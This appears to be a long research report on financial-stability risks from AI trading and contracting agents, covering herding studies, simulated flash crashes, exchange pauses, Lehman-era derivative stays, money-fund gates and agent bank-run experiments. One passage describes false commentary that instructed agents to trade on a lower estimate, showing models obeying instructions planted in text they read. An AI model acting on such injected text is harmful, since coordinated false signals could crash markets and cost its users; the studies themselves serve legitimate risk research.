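Ross and colleagues next simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They began with traders who placed random orders, then replaced more and more of them with AI agents that all ran on the same model. For each of the three models they tried, the price followed the true value more closely as the proportion of AI traders rose. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively, and 2.10 for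 Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded most cautiously.

The benefit disappeared when all the agents read the same false commentary. In every round, each agent received eight comments, all claiming that the stated value of the share was 25% to 30% too high. In AI-only markets, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards its true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Adding agents increased the error because each one made the same mistake.

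The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment may partly measure how readily models follow instructions in the text they read. That weakness would matter for contracts too, because if a thousand purchasing agents read the same report that a supplier is about to fail, they may all cancel their orders and cause the failure.

Other simulations also found that AI traders can price assets accurately and still act alike. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models played a trading game that tends to produce bubbles among people. The models mostly kept prices near the true value, and their final wealth varied less than that of human players. *Machine Spirits* (2026), however, concludes that markets with AI traders could behave in many ways and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

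### Whether AI agents follow the crowd

Agents can also act together because they copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that AI models did this less than human professionals. They repeated a 2009 experiment with AI models in place of the original 32 participants from London financial firms. Traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done. A trader herds by following the majority regardless of the private signal.

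The four models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models never herded in the basic experiment. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in about 5% or 6% of decisions.

The models' independence came partly from a mistake. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, so it chose to sell on a bad signal. Those values left out what the earlier purchases revealed. With that information included, the asset was worth 96 on a good signal and 83 on a bad one, so the profitable choice was to buy either way.

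In the revised version of their paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) corrected this mistake by telling the models when herding would be profitable. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Any firm that tunes its agents for profit therefore has a reason to make them herd.

These results do not contradict those of Ross and colleagues, because Hansen and Lee deliberately set aside the risk that traders all use similar models. Hansen and Lee's traders had separate private signals, so agents that followed their own signals often acted differently. The thousand sellers all see the same price, so agents that reliably follow their own information will all do the same thing without looking at one another.

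Models may also copy more when they have less to calculate. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents on 13 models to recommend songs from their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing these counts shifted the agents' choices away from their independent recommendations four to nine times as much as in a similar experiment with people. The people's rankings usually drifted back towards the songs they liked best, but most of the models' rankings did not. The comparison is loose because the people heard real music and downloaded it.

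More capable models copied less in the song experiment, but Ross and colleagues found that such models resembled one another more. Both findings can be true, because a better model may rely less on the crowd and still reach the same conclusion as other good models.

All of these experiments were run in calm conditions, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that nobody has tested whether AI agents herd more under stress. In their model, each agent gives some weight, *λ*, to what the others do, which multiplies the effect of a common shock by 1/(1 − *λ*), so a weight of 0.5 doubles it. A constant weight only magnifies an existing risk, but a weight that rises in a crisis creates a new one, even if every agent runs on a different model.

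They call this rise a conjecture and propose testing it by rerunning Hansen and Lee's game with less time to decide, poor or conflicting signals, or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. If the agents copied no more than before, this particular danger would disappear from the model.

### Four hundred agents and a fake headline

Prompt instructions may not be the best way to control herding. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites earlier work which found that changing a system's structure worked better. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven had public code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

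To see what harm these gaps might cause, the researchers first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares. Some prompts included an unsourced headline claiming that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. When the prompt included the headline, DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time, and OpenAI's sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

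The models differed more when they saw only a falling price. OpenAI's model did not trade. DeepSeek's usually sold after a large fall if it had already lost money, while Google's sometimes bought.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one share with a true value of $100. Up to 800 agents each held 300 shares and chose each action with the frequency the models had shown. The agents took turns, each deciding once every four minutes, about as long as a popular published system takes. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above $100.

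Without AI agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. This rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 300. Together, the 200 agents held only half as many shares as a large seller whose orders lowered the price by 2.6% in the same market. But each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

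The agents could also worsen a crash they did not start. A burst of outside selling like the one in May 2010 lowered the price by 9.2% without the agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%. Faster models would therefore make such crashes worse.

Varying the agents' timing made more difference than mixing models. When the agents used a mixture of the three models, the headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents, because all three models tended to sell in response to it. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

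A real market for a large company's shares is much deeper than this simulated one. In a version five times as deep, 1,500 agents still crashed the market every time. That is about 1% of the number of AI trading accounts the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although those accounts do not all hold the same share or use the same model.

### Why the exchange pause failed

Wang and Saxena tested the US pause for single stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down, alongside three controls on the agents. The first, which they call a fast path, freezes all the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The second bars any agent from holding more than 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost more than 3%. Ordinary code enforces these first two controls, so neither waits for a model's output. The third requires a second source before an agent may act on a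 headline.

The table gives the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Large seller | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
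| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived over four minutes. The average fell along with the price, so the price never stayed at the 5% limit for the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause. In the larger crash, trading paused about twice per run. This removed more than half of the extra fall that the agents caused, although their orders stayed in the queue during the pauses.

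The fast path reacted much earlier. Its threshold, estimated from the normal noise in the simulation, was a fall of only about 0.2% within a minute. An exchange could hardly stop all trading over such a small move, but a broker can freeze its AI agents at that threshold because everyone else can keep trading. In the simulation, the remaining traders bought the cheap shares and the price recovered.

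This sensitivity causes some false alarms. In a calm hour, the fast path froze the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Google agents 2.4 times. The Google agents moved the price more by buying after small falls. A looser threshold reduced the averages to 0.2 freezes for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Google, and still prevented most of the damage.

The hard limits were slower, since an agent had to lose money before they applied. In 6% of headline runs, the agents sold soon enough to cause a crash anyway. The loss limit stopped an agent from trading but did not sell its shares. With a stop-loss instead, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

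The fast path relies on the favourable assumption that the simulated market always has other traders ready to buy. Brunnermeier warned that in real markets, freezing the algorithms could remove the main buyers. Wang and Saxena's results support freezing AI agents while they are a minority whose sales others can absorb, but do not show that it would work in a market made up mostly of such agents.

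### From selling shares to breaking contracts

None of these experiments tested whether a model would keep a promise. A trader owes nobody anything after selling a share, whereas a seller who breaches a contract leaves a buyer without the goods. Some models may be more reluctant to breach a contract than to sell a share, so the trading results cannot show how many agents would breach at a given price.

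Simulated markets are better evidence about how agents respond to shared information. The same headline led three companies' models to the same decision, and that finding doesn't depend on the agents trading shares. A platform should therefore expect a false price feed or a rumour about a supplier to reach many contracting agents at once. Requiring a second source before an agent may end a contract would be a simple precaution, though in the simulation it had no effect when agents were reacting to a real price change.

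Freezing contracts is harder than freezing trades. An investor still has the shares when a broker blocks a sale, but a seller can still fail to deliver after a platform blocks a notice of termination. The simulated price also recovered because cheap shares attract buyers, whereas a broken contract doesn't attract anyone to rescue it.

Damage would also spread differently. In the simulation, each sale lowered the price, which gave other agents a reason to sell. Breaches spread harm by leaving agents short of cash, so a pause that works well against falling prices may do little for a buyer that is running out of money.

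The stop-loss result applies more easily to contracting agents. Suppose a firm's agent automatically ends its contracts once its losses reach a set limit. The firms on the other side then lose money, their agents reach their own limits, and they end contracts too. It would be safer for an agent that reaches its limit to stop taking on new contracts and hand the existing ones to a person, who would still have to perform them.

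Researchers could use the same methods to test breach directly by giving each model the seller's contract at prices of 115, 130 and 160, stating the expected damages, and counting how many copies breach at each price. If breaches rose gradually with price, a platform would have some warning and time to slow them down. If nearly all the copies started breaching at the same price, the platform would have to rely on measures already in place, such as a bond.

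## Legal limits on leaving contracts: stays after Lehman and gates on money market funds

Some pauses in bankruptcy law and financial regulation stop people from leaving deals they have already made, which makes them closer than trading halts to what a platform for AI contracting agents would need. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, US regulators made a short stay on derivatives contracts part of their plans for the next large bank failure. In 2014 they also allowed money market funds to suspend withdrawals for up to two weeks, but they repealed that rule in 2023 because it seemed to have encouraged a run.

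### The automatic stay and its exemption

When a US company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay immediately bars creditors from suing for their money or seizing collateral without the court's permission. Suppliers and customers generally cannot end a contract just because the company has filed, even if the contract allows it. The stay prevents a race in which the fastest creditors seize the assets of a business that might be worth more whole.

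Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, are largely exempt from the stay. Right after a bankruptcy filing, the other party may end its contracts, set off what each side owes and sell any collateral it holds (Fleming and Sarkar, *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*).

The usual argument for the exemption is that it prevents contagion. Derivatives can gain or lose value within hours, so a bank stuck for months in contracts with a bankrupt firm might lose enough to fail too. A quick exit protects that bank, but the argument leaves out the effect of everyone exiting at once.

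### Lehman's 900,000 trades

Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. According to Wiggins and Metrick (2019), Lehman was party to 906,000 derivative transactions under 6,120 master agreements. The transactions had a notional value (the sum used to calculate payments) of about $35 trillion, roughly 5% of the world total.

Many of these contracts were with a subsidiary, Lehman Brothers Special Financing, which did not file for bankruptcy until 3 October. But the parent had guaranteed the subsidiary's contracts, so the parent's filing alone allowed the other parties to leave (Summe, 2011). About 80% of them did so within five weeks. Across the whole group, 733,000 trades had ended by 13 November.

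Parties that would have owed Lehman money if they ended their contracts typically kept the contracts in place but stopped making regular payments, on the grounds that Lehman was in default. Each party chose whatever cost it least, like the thousand sellers in the earlier example.

For example, suppose a wholesaler has agreed to buy one unit from each of fifty sellers at 100, and to sell one to each of fifty customers at the same price. The market price is now 130, so the wholesaler's gain of 30 on each purchase contract offsets its loss of 30 on each sale contract. If it goes bankrupt for an unrelated reason, the customers end their contracts and claim 30 each, or 1,500. The sellers would owe 30 each if they ended theirs, so they keep them open and stop delivering. The wholesaler then owes the customers 1,500 and, for the time being, collects nothing from the sellers.

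Something similar happened to Lehman's US brokerage, which held futures and options at the CME largely to offset the risk on the group's swaps (contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another). Once the swaps ended, these positions became plain bets, and the brokerage lost more than $1.2 billion when the exchange forced it to give them up.

Estimates of the damage vary. Roe and Adams (2014) argue in *Restructuring Failed Financial Firms in Bankruptcy* that the terminations destroyed considerable value beyond the losses that sank Lehman, whose financial portfolio was thought to show a paper profit of over $20 billion. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abrupt filing cost the estate up to $75 billion, though that figure covers the whole disorderly failure, not just the terminations. They also report the opposing view that Lehman lost little on its derivatives because the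 court later overturned counterparties' overstated claims.

Most of the contracts ended within weeks, but those with large institutions took several years. Settlement took even longer because the two sides had to agree on a value for every trade. Lehman had settled 46% of its contracts by September 2010 and 84% by the end of 2012. Compensation that slow would not help the buyers in the earlier example who could bear their loss but needed cash the same day.

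Trades that went through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and collects collateral from both, mostly fared better. LCH.Clearnet dealt with 66,000 of Lehman's interest rate swaps, with a notional value of $9 trillion, within three weeks. The collateral Lehman had already posted covered the losses.

### A stay of a day or two

When a US bank fails, a receiver takes over, usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* explains. The bank does not go through ordinary bankruptcy. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created a similar process, called resolution, for other large financial firms.

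Under both regimes, a stay begins when the receiver takes over and lasts until 5 p.m. on the next business day. During that time, nobody may end a derivatives contract merely because the firm has failed. The receiver looks for a solvent firm to take the contracts, such as another bank or a temporary "bridge" bank that the FDIC sets up. It must transfer all of a counterparty's contracts or none, so it cannot sell the profitable ones and abandon the rest. After a transfer, the counterparty can no longer end its contracts because of the failure, but they are now with a firm that can pay. If there is no transfer, the counterparty regains the right to end them when the stay expires.

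In the wholesaler's case, a solvent rival could take over all hundred contracts during the stay. The sellers would deliver, the customers would get their goods, and nobody would have a claim for 1,500.

Under these laws, a foreign court might ignore an American stay, and some parties could still end their contracts with a healthy subsidiary because its parent had failed. The Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017) addressed both gaps. The rule requires the largest banks to write the stay into their derivatives contracts, so that a foreign court can enforce it as a term the parties agreed to. It also bans most cross-default rights, which let a party end a contract with one company because another in its group has failed.

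The ban supports a plan in which only the parent company enters resolution. The parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors absorb the group's losses, while the subsidiaries keep trading and paying their debts. The plan would fail if the parent's failure let counterparties end their contracts with the subsidiaries, as it did at Lehman.

The 2017 rule covers only banks whose failure could threaten the whole financial system. It limits other firms' rights against those banks, but not the banks' rights against them. A firm that the bank fails to pay can still leave the contract.

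Rewriting every contract separately would have been slow, so the Federal Reserve (2017) let banks comply by signing a standard protocol from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, an industry body. A firm that signs the protocol amends its contracts with all other signatories at once. Compliance was phased in from January 2019. The stay under the rule generally lasts 48 hours, according to a law firm's summary, Martin LLP's *Swap Termination Provisions* (2017).

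The US bank failures of 2023 tested only part of this system. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March, and by Monday the FDIC had moved its deposits and nearly all its assets to a bridge bank. It did the same for Signature Bank over that weekend. The stay is meant to allow such quick transfers, but neither bank was a major derivatives dealer, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a stay could keep a portfolio like Lehman's intact. Credit Suisse was much closer to Lehman in size and complexity, but UBS agreed to buy it that month before it entered resolution.

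### Gates on money market funds

A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it out for short periods. Investors can withdraw their money any day, but the fund cannot always sell its loans that quickly. "Prime" funds, which lend to banks and companies, suffered a severe run in 2008.

Rules that the SEC approved in 2014, and that took effect in 2016, required prime funds to publish their weekly liquid assets every day. These are cash, certain government debt and loans that the fund can turn into cash within a week. If they fell below 30% of the fund's total assets, its board could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%, or impose a gate that stopped all withdrawals for up to ten business days. The SEC hoped these measures would give investors time to calm down. Two of its five commissioners voted against the rules, and one, Kara Stein, warned that investors would rush to leave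 before a board could impose a gate.

Simple arithmetic shows how close a gate could be. If a fund starts with a share *L* of its assets in liquid form and pays withdrawals only from those, it reaches the threshold once investors have withdrawn a share *w* of the fund, where

(*L* − *w*)/(1 − *w*) = 0.3, so *w* = (*L* − 0.3)/0.7.

| Liquid assets at the start | Withdrawals that bring the fund to 30% |
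|---|---|
| 35% | 7% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 45% | 21% |

Each withdrawal therefore brings the remaining investors closer to a gate. They have little reason to wait, since at an annual interest rate of 2%, $100 in the fund earns about four cents a week. A company that needs the $100 for wages will give up four cents to avoid even a small chance of losing access to it for two weeks.

Marco Cipriani, Antoine Martin, Patrick McCabe and Bruno Parigi had modelled this danger in 2014. In their model, some investors learn that a fund's assets may have lost value and will soon find out whether they have. If the fund can never restrict withdrawals, these investors can wait and leave only if the news is bad. But if the fund can impose a gate or a fee, investors who wait may be blocked or charged when they try to leave, so in some cases they leave before they know. Such a pre-emptive run can happen even at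 a fund whose assets turn out to be sound. Once a run is under way, a gate can be the best choice for the investors who remain, so a board cannot credibly promise never to use it. The magnet effect on stock exchanges works similarly.

### The run of March 2020

When Covid-19 spread to the United States, institutional investors withdrew $96 billion, about 30% of their holdings, from prime funds in the two weeks from 9 March 2020. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) asked in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* whether the threshold had made the run worse.

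They compared each fund's daily withdrawals with its most recently published liquid assets. The two had no clear link in normal times, but during the crisis, each percentage point less of liquid assets was associated with about 0.14 percentage points more in daily withdrawals. A fund with 35% in liquid assets would have lost roughly an extra 1.4% of its money each day compared with a fund with 45%, at a time when the average fund was losing nearly 3% a day. The link was about a third stronger for funds below 40% than for funds above 50%.

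Two checks suggest that investors were reacting to the threat of a gate and not only to a shortage of cash. First, funds also had to publish their daily liquid assets, which they could turn into cash overnight. A nervous investor should care about these even more, but gates did not depend on them, and they had no significant effect on withdrawals. Second, withdrawals did not speed up near the 30% level in the run of 2008, before gates existed, and the effect of weekly liquid assets on withdrawals was only about a seventh as large.

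This is good evidence that the threshold influenced which funds investors left first. The evidence that it made the overall run larger is weaker, because prime funds also lost about 30% of their institutional money in 2008. The 2008 and 2020 shocks were different, and nobody can know how much investors would have withdrawn in 2020 without the rule.

The threshold also changed what fund managers did. According to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), managers seem to have sold longer-term assets in a frozen market because they were afraid to use the liquid assets they held to pay departing investors. No fund imposed a gate or a fee, not even the one prime fund that Li and colleagues found below 30%. That fund kept losing money and decided to close that July.

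The run ended after the Federal Reserve offered cheap loans to banks that bought assets from the funds. It announced the programme on 18 March and opened it on 23 March, two weeks after the run began.

### Why the SEC moved from gates to fees

In 2023 the SEC removed the gates and raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. A fund can still stop withdrawals permanently if it is closing down and meets certain conditions, such as having less than 10% in weekly liquid assets.

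Some fund companies wanted to keep temporary gates but drop the threshold, leaving the decision to each board. The SEC refused because investors would still fear a gate and would have even less idea when to expect one.

Instead, institutional prime funds must charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a day. The fee makes departing investors cover the cost of their exit but still lets them leave. The SEC also considered this trigger harder to anticipate. Investors can see a fund's liquid assets from the day before and predict that they will soon fall below 30%, but today's withdrawals depend on the separate decisions of many investors with different needs.

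Fees can cause pre-emptive runs too, since an investor who may need the money tomorrow has a reason to withdraw it today, while withdrawals are free. In *Redemption Fees and Gates in the Lab*, Kiss, Rosa García and Voellmy (2025) tested both measures on people in a laboratory experiment. Gates did not reduce runs, while fees reduced them slightly, and only after some time.

### What separates a stay from a gate

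| | Stay on derivatives | Gate on a money market fund |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A regulator puts the firm into resolution | The fund's published ratio falls below 30% and its board decides to act |
| Length | One or two days | Up to ten business days |
| Who has to wait | The failed firm's derivatives counterparties | Every investor in the fund |
| What they lose | The right to end a contract because of the failure | Access to their own cash |
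| Leaving beforehand | Difficult | Free on any business day |
| What can happen during the pause | A solvent firm takes over the contracts | The fund waits for its loans to mature |

The two cases differ in too many ways to prove which difference matters most, but it is probably whether people can leave beforehand. A gate encourages a run because investors can withdraw all their money the day before it takes effect. A derivatives contract usually runs to a fixed date, so most counterparties cannot simply leave when they get nervous.

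Even so, some of Lehman's counterparties got out in the days before the bankruptcy by transferring their trades to other dealers. Lehman had to give up the collateral that went with those trades, which drained its cash. A stay that begins only when a firm fails can't prevent this. Stays may also look better than gates mainly because they have had fewer hard tests.

The pause also needs a purpose. A receiver can spend a weekend finding a new owner for the contracts, and if it succeeds, the people who waited are better off than if they had all left. A two-week gate may give a fund time to collect on some loans, but its investors still want their money when the gate lifts.

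### When every party watches the threshold

In March 2020, professional investors followed the 30% threshold closely, but retail investors did not withdraw money any faster from funds near it than from other retail funds. Ordinary savers probably never checked. AI agents would not overlook the threshold in this way, because they can check a published number every second with almost no effort. They would also withdraw too quickly to give officials the two weeks they had in 2020 to put together a rescue.

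Keeping the threshold secret would not solve the problem, for the reason the SEC gave when it rejected gates that had no threshold. The SEC's newer trigger, which depends on other people's choices, may also fail for AI agents. It works for investors because they decide separately and for different reasons. An agent that shares a model with a thousand others can estimate what they will do by working out what it would do itself. If it would leave, it can expect the limit to be reached that day and try to leave first.

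Bankruptcy law offers a better model. If a company pays some of its creditors shortly before it files, the court can make them return the money, which reduces the reward for getting out first. Fleming and Sarkar note that derivatives are largely exempt from this rule too. A contracting platform could likewise apply each pause to all termination notices from the previous 24 hours. Sellers afraid of being trapped by a halt, as in the earlier example, would then gain nothing by breaching a day early. But no exit would be final for 24 hours, so a seller with a good reason to leave would have to wait that long before safely promising the goods to someone else. The look-back would also miss parties that stop performing without giving notice, as those who owed Lehman money did.

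Transferring contracts would do little against a correlated breach. A receiver can rescue a failed firm's contracts by moving them to a healthy firm that can perform them, but when a thousand solvent sellers refuse to deliver, there is no failed firm to take over. Transfer would suit an emergency such as the bankruptcy of one large trading firm whose agent holds thousands of matched contracts.

The ban on cross-default rights would help more, because it protects the next firms in the chain. A buyer with enough cash to replace the goods its seller withheld may still fail if the agents of its lender and its other suppliers all cancel when they read about the seller's breach. A standard term could bar them from leaving for that reason alone while the buyer still pays on time. Like the derivatives protocol, the term could cover all of a firm's contracts once the firm signed. Because it would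 apply from the start, agents would have no reason to leave early to beat a threshold. Firms can also agree to a standstill among themselves once trouble begins.

### The cost of making people wait

A stay protects the failing firm and the wider market partly at the expense of the counterparties that must wait. Suppose a seller that agreed to a price of 100 fails when the market price is 130, and its buyer must wait two days before ending the contract and buying elsewhere. If the market price rises to 145 during the wait, the buyer's loss grows from 30 to 45. Early estimates suggested that Lehman's creditors would recover about 21 cents on the dollar. At that rate, the buyer recovers only about 3 of the extra 15. The price could equally have fallen, but the buyer did not choose to take that risk. Firms that expect such delays may also charge more for their contracts.

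A pause can also block breaches that ought to happen. In the earlier example of efficient breach, a seller promised a machine for 100 to a buyer who valued it at 120, then a third firm offered 150. If that offer expires while a platform has frozen all terminations, the machine goes to the buyer who values it less, and at least 30 of value is lost. A pause would be even worse if it forced a firm to keep supplying a customer that had stopped paying.

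The Federal Reserve answers the first complaint by arguing that the right to leave benefits each party but can make all of them worse off when everyone uses it at once. The stay also limits the burden on parties by lasting only a day or two and blocking only exits triggered by the failure itself, so a party that has not received a payment can still leave. A platform could copy both limits.

To allow efficient breaches, a platform could let any seller leave during a pause once that seller has paid the buyer's full loss. The machine seller would pay 20, collect 150 and end up 30 better off than if it had performed. Each of the thousand sellers would have to pay 30 to escape a contract that costs 30 to perform, so none would gain by leaving. Buyers would also get their money the same day instead of years later. This rule would extend the SEC's move from gates to fees by setting the fee for leaving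 equal to the harm caused.

That harm is hard to work out within minutes. For a standard good, the platform can use the market price. But only the buyer knows that the machine is worth 120 to it, and a buyer who hopes for a larger payment may claim 160. The seller would then have to pay 60 to leave, which is more than the 50 it gains from the better offer, so it would still deliver the machine to the firm that values it less.

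## Standstill agreements among AI agents in simulated runs

A legal stay binds creditors whether or not they agree to it. Creditors can also agree to wait, and AI agents could negotiate such a standstill within seconds if they were willing to sign it. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would sign a standstill and whether it would stop a run. Their test, FRAIL, is closer to a default cascade than the trading simulations are, because its agents decide whether to leave money with a firm that fails if too many of them withdraw.

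### A bank, a borrower and a crowdfunding campaign

FRAIL has three simulated settings. In each one, the firm at the centre can pay everybody if enough agents keep their money in.

In the bank run, fifteen depositors hold 15 units of money between them. In each of twelve rounds, a depositor can withdraw everything or stay. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying to the end pays 1.114. The bank has 1.125 in cash. Its other assets will be worth 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if sold early. The bank fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal or if its remaining assets would not cover its remaining debts.

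In the debt rollover, eight lenders have each lent one unit to a borrower whose assets pay out between rounds 4 and 7. Two loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A lender whose loan is due can take the money or extend the loan for another round at 2% interest. The borrower has almost no cash and gets only 0.70 per unit for assets it sells early.

In the crowdfunding campaign, fifteen backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs fourteen. If the project launches, each backer receives 1.15. Until then, pledged money earns nothing, while money in the bank earns 3% a round. If the project has not launched after nine rounds, the backers get their pledges back.

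The researchers used seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3. In each setting, they ran each model five times without a remedy and five times with each of three remedies, for a total of 420 runs. All the agents in a run used the same model. Each agent stated a probability and the software used it to draw the action at random, so two agents with identical views could still act differently.

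### How cautious exits broke sound firms

In runs without a remedy, the agents could not communicate and saw only the firm's overall figures from the previous round. No prompt told them to cause trouble, but 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed. In crowdfunding, where hesitating destroys nothing, a smaller share of projects, 23%, failed to launch.

The bank's figures show how this happens. To pay out one unit after its cash has gone, the bank has to sell assets that would have been worth 1.33 at the end, and it escapes a debt of only 1.114. Each such withdrawal therefore costs it about 0.22. If *W* is the total that depositors have withdrawn, the bank becomes insolvent when

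1.131 × [15.075 − (*W* − 1.125)/0.85] < 1.114 × (15 − *W*),

which happens once *W* passes 8.48, or 57% of deposits.

A depositor who stays gains 0.114 per unit if the bank survives. If it fails just past that point, the remaining depositors get back about 0.84 per unit, losing about 0.16. On these figures, leaving is better than staying to the end when the chance of failure is above roughly 41%. Each agent that leaves weakens the bank and gives the others more reason to follow.

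The borrower is even more fragile. If both lenders with loans due in round 1 demand repayment, it has to sell assets with a face value of 2.63. That leaves it with assets of 6.87 against future debts of 6.89, so two of its eight lenders can make it insolvent. Of the 29 failures, 26 happened before the borrower's first assets had paid out.

Fu and colleagues deliberately made the settings fragile, and the bank-run prompt included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may signal higher risk, which may have encouraged some agents to withdraw. But even when they gave the banks more cash and better assets, in a further test on four of the models, only 3 of 20 survived without a remedy.

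Research published by the European Central Bank (ECB) also found that AI investors' decisions depended on what they expected one another to do. When a fund's finances improved, more investors expected others to stay, and fewer withdrew their money. The ECB suggests giving each investor some private, imprecise information about the fund, so that it doesn't have to rely only on guesses about the others.

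### Three ways to promise to stay

Fu and colleagues tested three remedies, all voluntary.

With paid commitments, the bank, borrower or founder offers to pay chosen agents for promising not to leave for a set time. An agent that accepts cannot back out, and it receives the payment only if the firm succeeds.

With a standstill, the firm asks for the same promise but pays nothing. A signer may give notice that it wants to leave, but its money stays locked in until the next round.

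The agents organise a coalition themselves. Members can see who else has joined and how much money the group has locked in, and they can vote to tell outsiders the total. A member must give three rounds' notice before leaving the bank-run coalition. Other members may decide to leave too during that time, and nobody who has left can rejoin.

The table gives the share of runs in which the firm survived or the project launched.

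| Setting | No remedy | Paid commitments | Standstill | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Debt rollover | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Crowdfunding | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Standstills and coalitions look equally effective here, with gaps of only one or two runs out of 35. When Fu and colleagues made conditions harsher for four of the models, coalitions saved 15 of 20 banks and standstills only 6, while standstills saved 16 of 20 borrowers and coalitions only 5. Coalitions may have protected banks better because they require longer notice, and depositors can otherwise leave in any round. Standstills may have worked better for borrowers because a borrower can propose one directly to the lenders whose loans fall due first, whereas a coalition has to wait for those lenders to join. The experiment did not test either explanation.

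### The models that coalitions did not help

The averages hide large differences between models. This table gives the number of firms that survived out of five.

| Model | Bank: no remedy | Bank: standstill | Bank: coalition | Borrower: no remedy | Borrower: standstill | Borrower: coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
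| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Coalitions saved every bank whose depositor agents used one of the five models from outside OpenAI. With the two GPT models, coalitions saved one of twenty firms (banks and borrowers combined), while standstills saved five and payments saved four. DeepSeek's depositors never needed help, but its lenders ruined every borrower until the lenders could form a coalition. In crowdfunding, Claude Sonnet 5's agents never launched a project unless the founder paid them to commit.

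Five runs are too few to rank the models with confidence. A model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. GPT-5.6 Terra also did better when the bank's position was worse. In the harsher version, coalitions saved three of its five banks and standstills saved all five. An operator could not safely use these results to predict whether a given model will join a standstill.

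### Why early promises mattered more than payment

The success rate was 82% in runs where more than 45% of the money or pledges had been committed within the first three rounds, and 37% in runs where 10% or less had been. This comparison overstates the benefit of the remedies, because the low group includes all the runs in which agents had no way to commit. With those runs excluded, bank survival still rose from 58% where early commitment was lowest to 91% where it was highest.

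Part of the effect comes from the bank's failure threshold. The bank fails only after losing 8.48 of its 15 units, so once depositors have locked in the other 6.52 (43%), the rest can leave without making it insolvent. Coalition members locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. A coalition can therefore save the bank without persuading most depositors, provided it forms before many have left.

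The promises also seem to have reassured agents that had not made any. With coalitions, the average chance that an uncommitted depositor would withdraw stayed near 20%, while without a remedy it climbed towards 53%. One Claude Sonnet 5 depositor that had not signed the bank's standstill noted that others had locked in 5.604 units and that nobody had withdrawn, and put its own chance of withdrawing at 5%.

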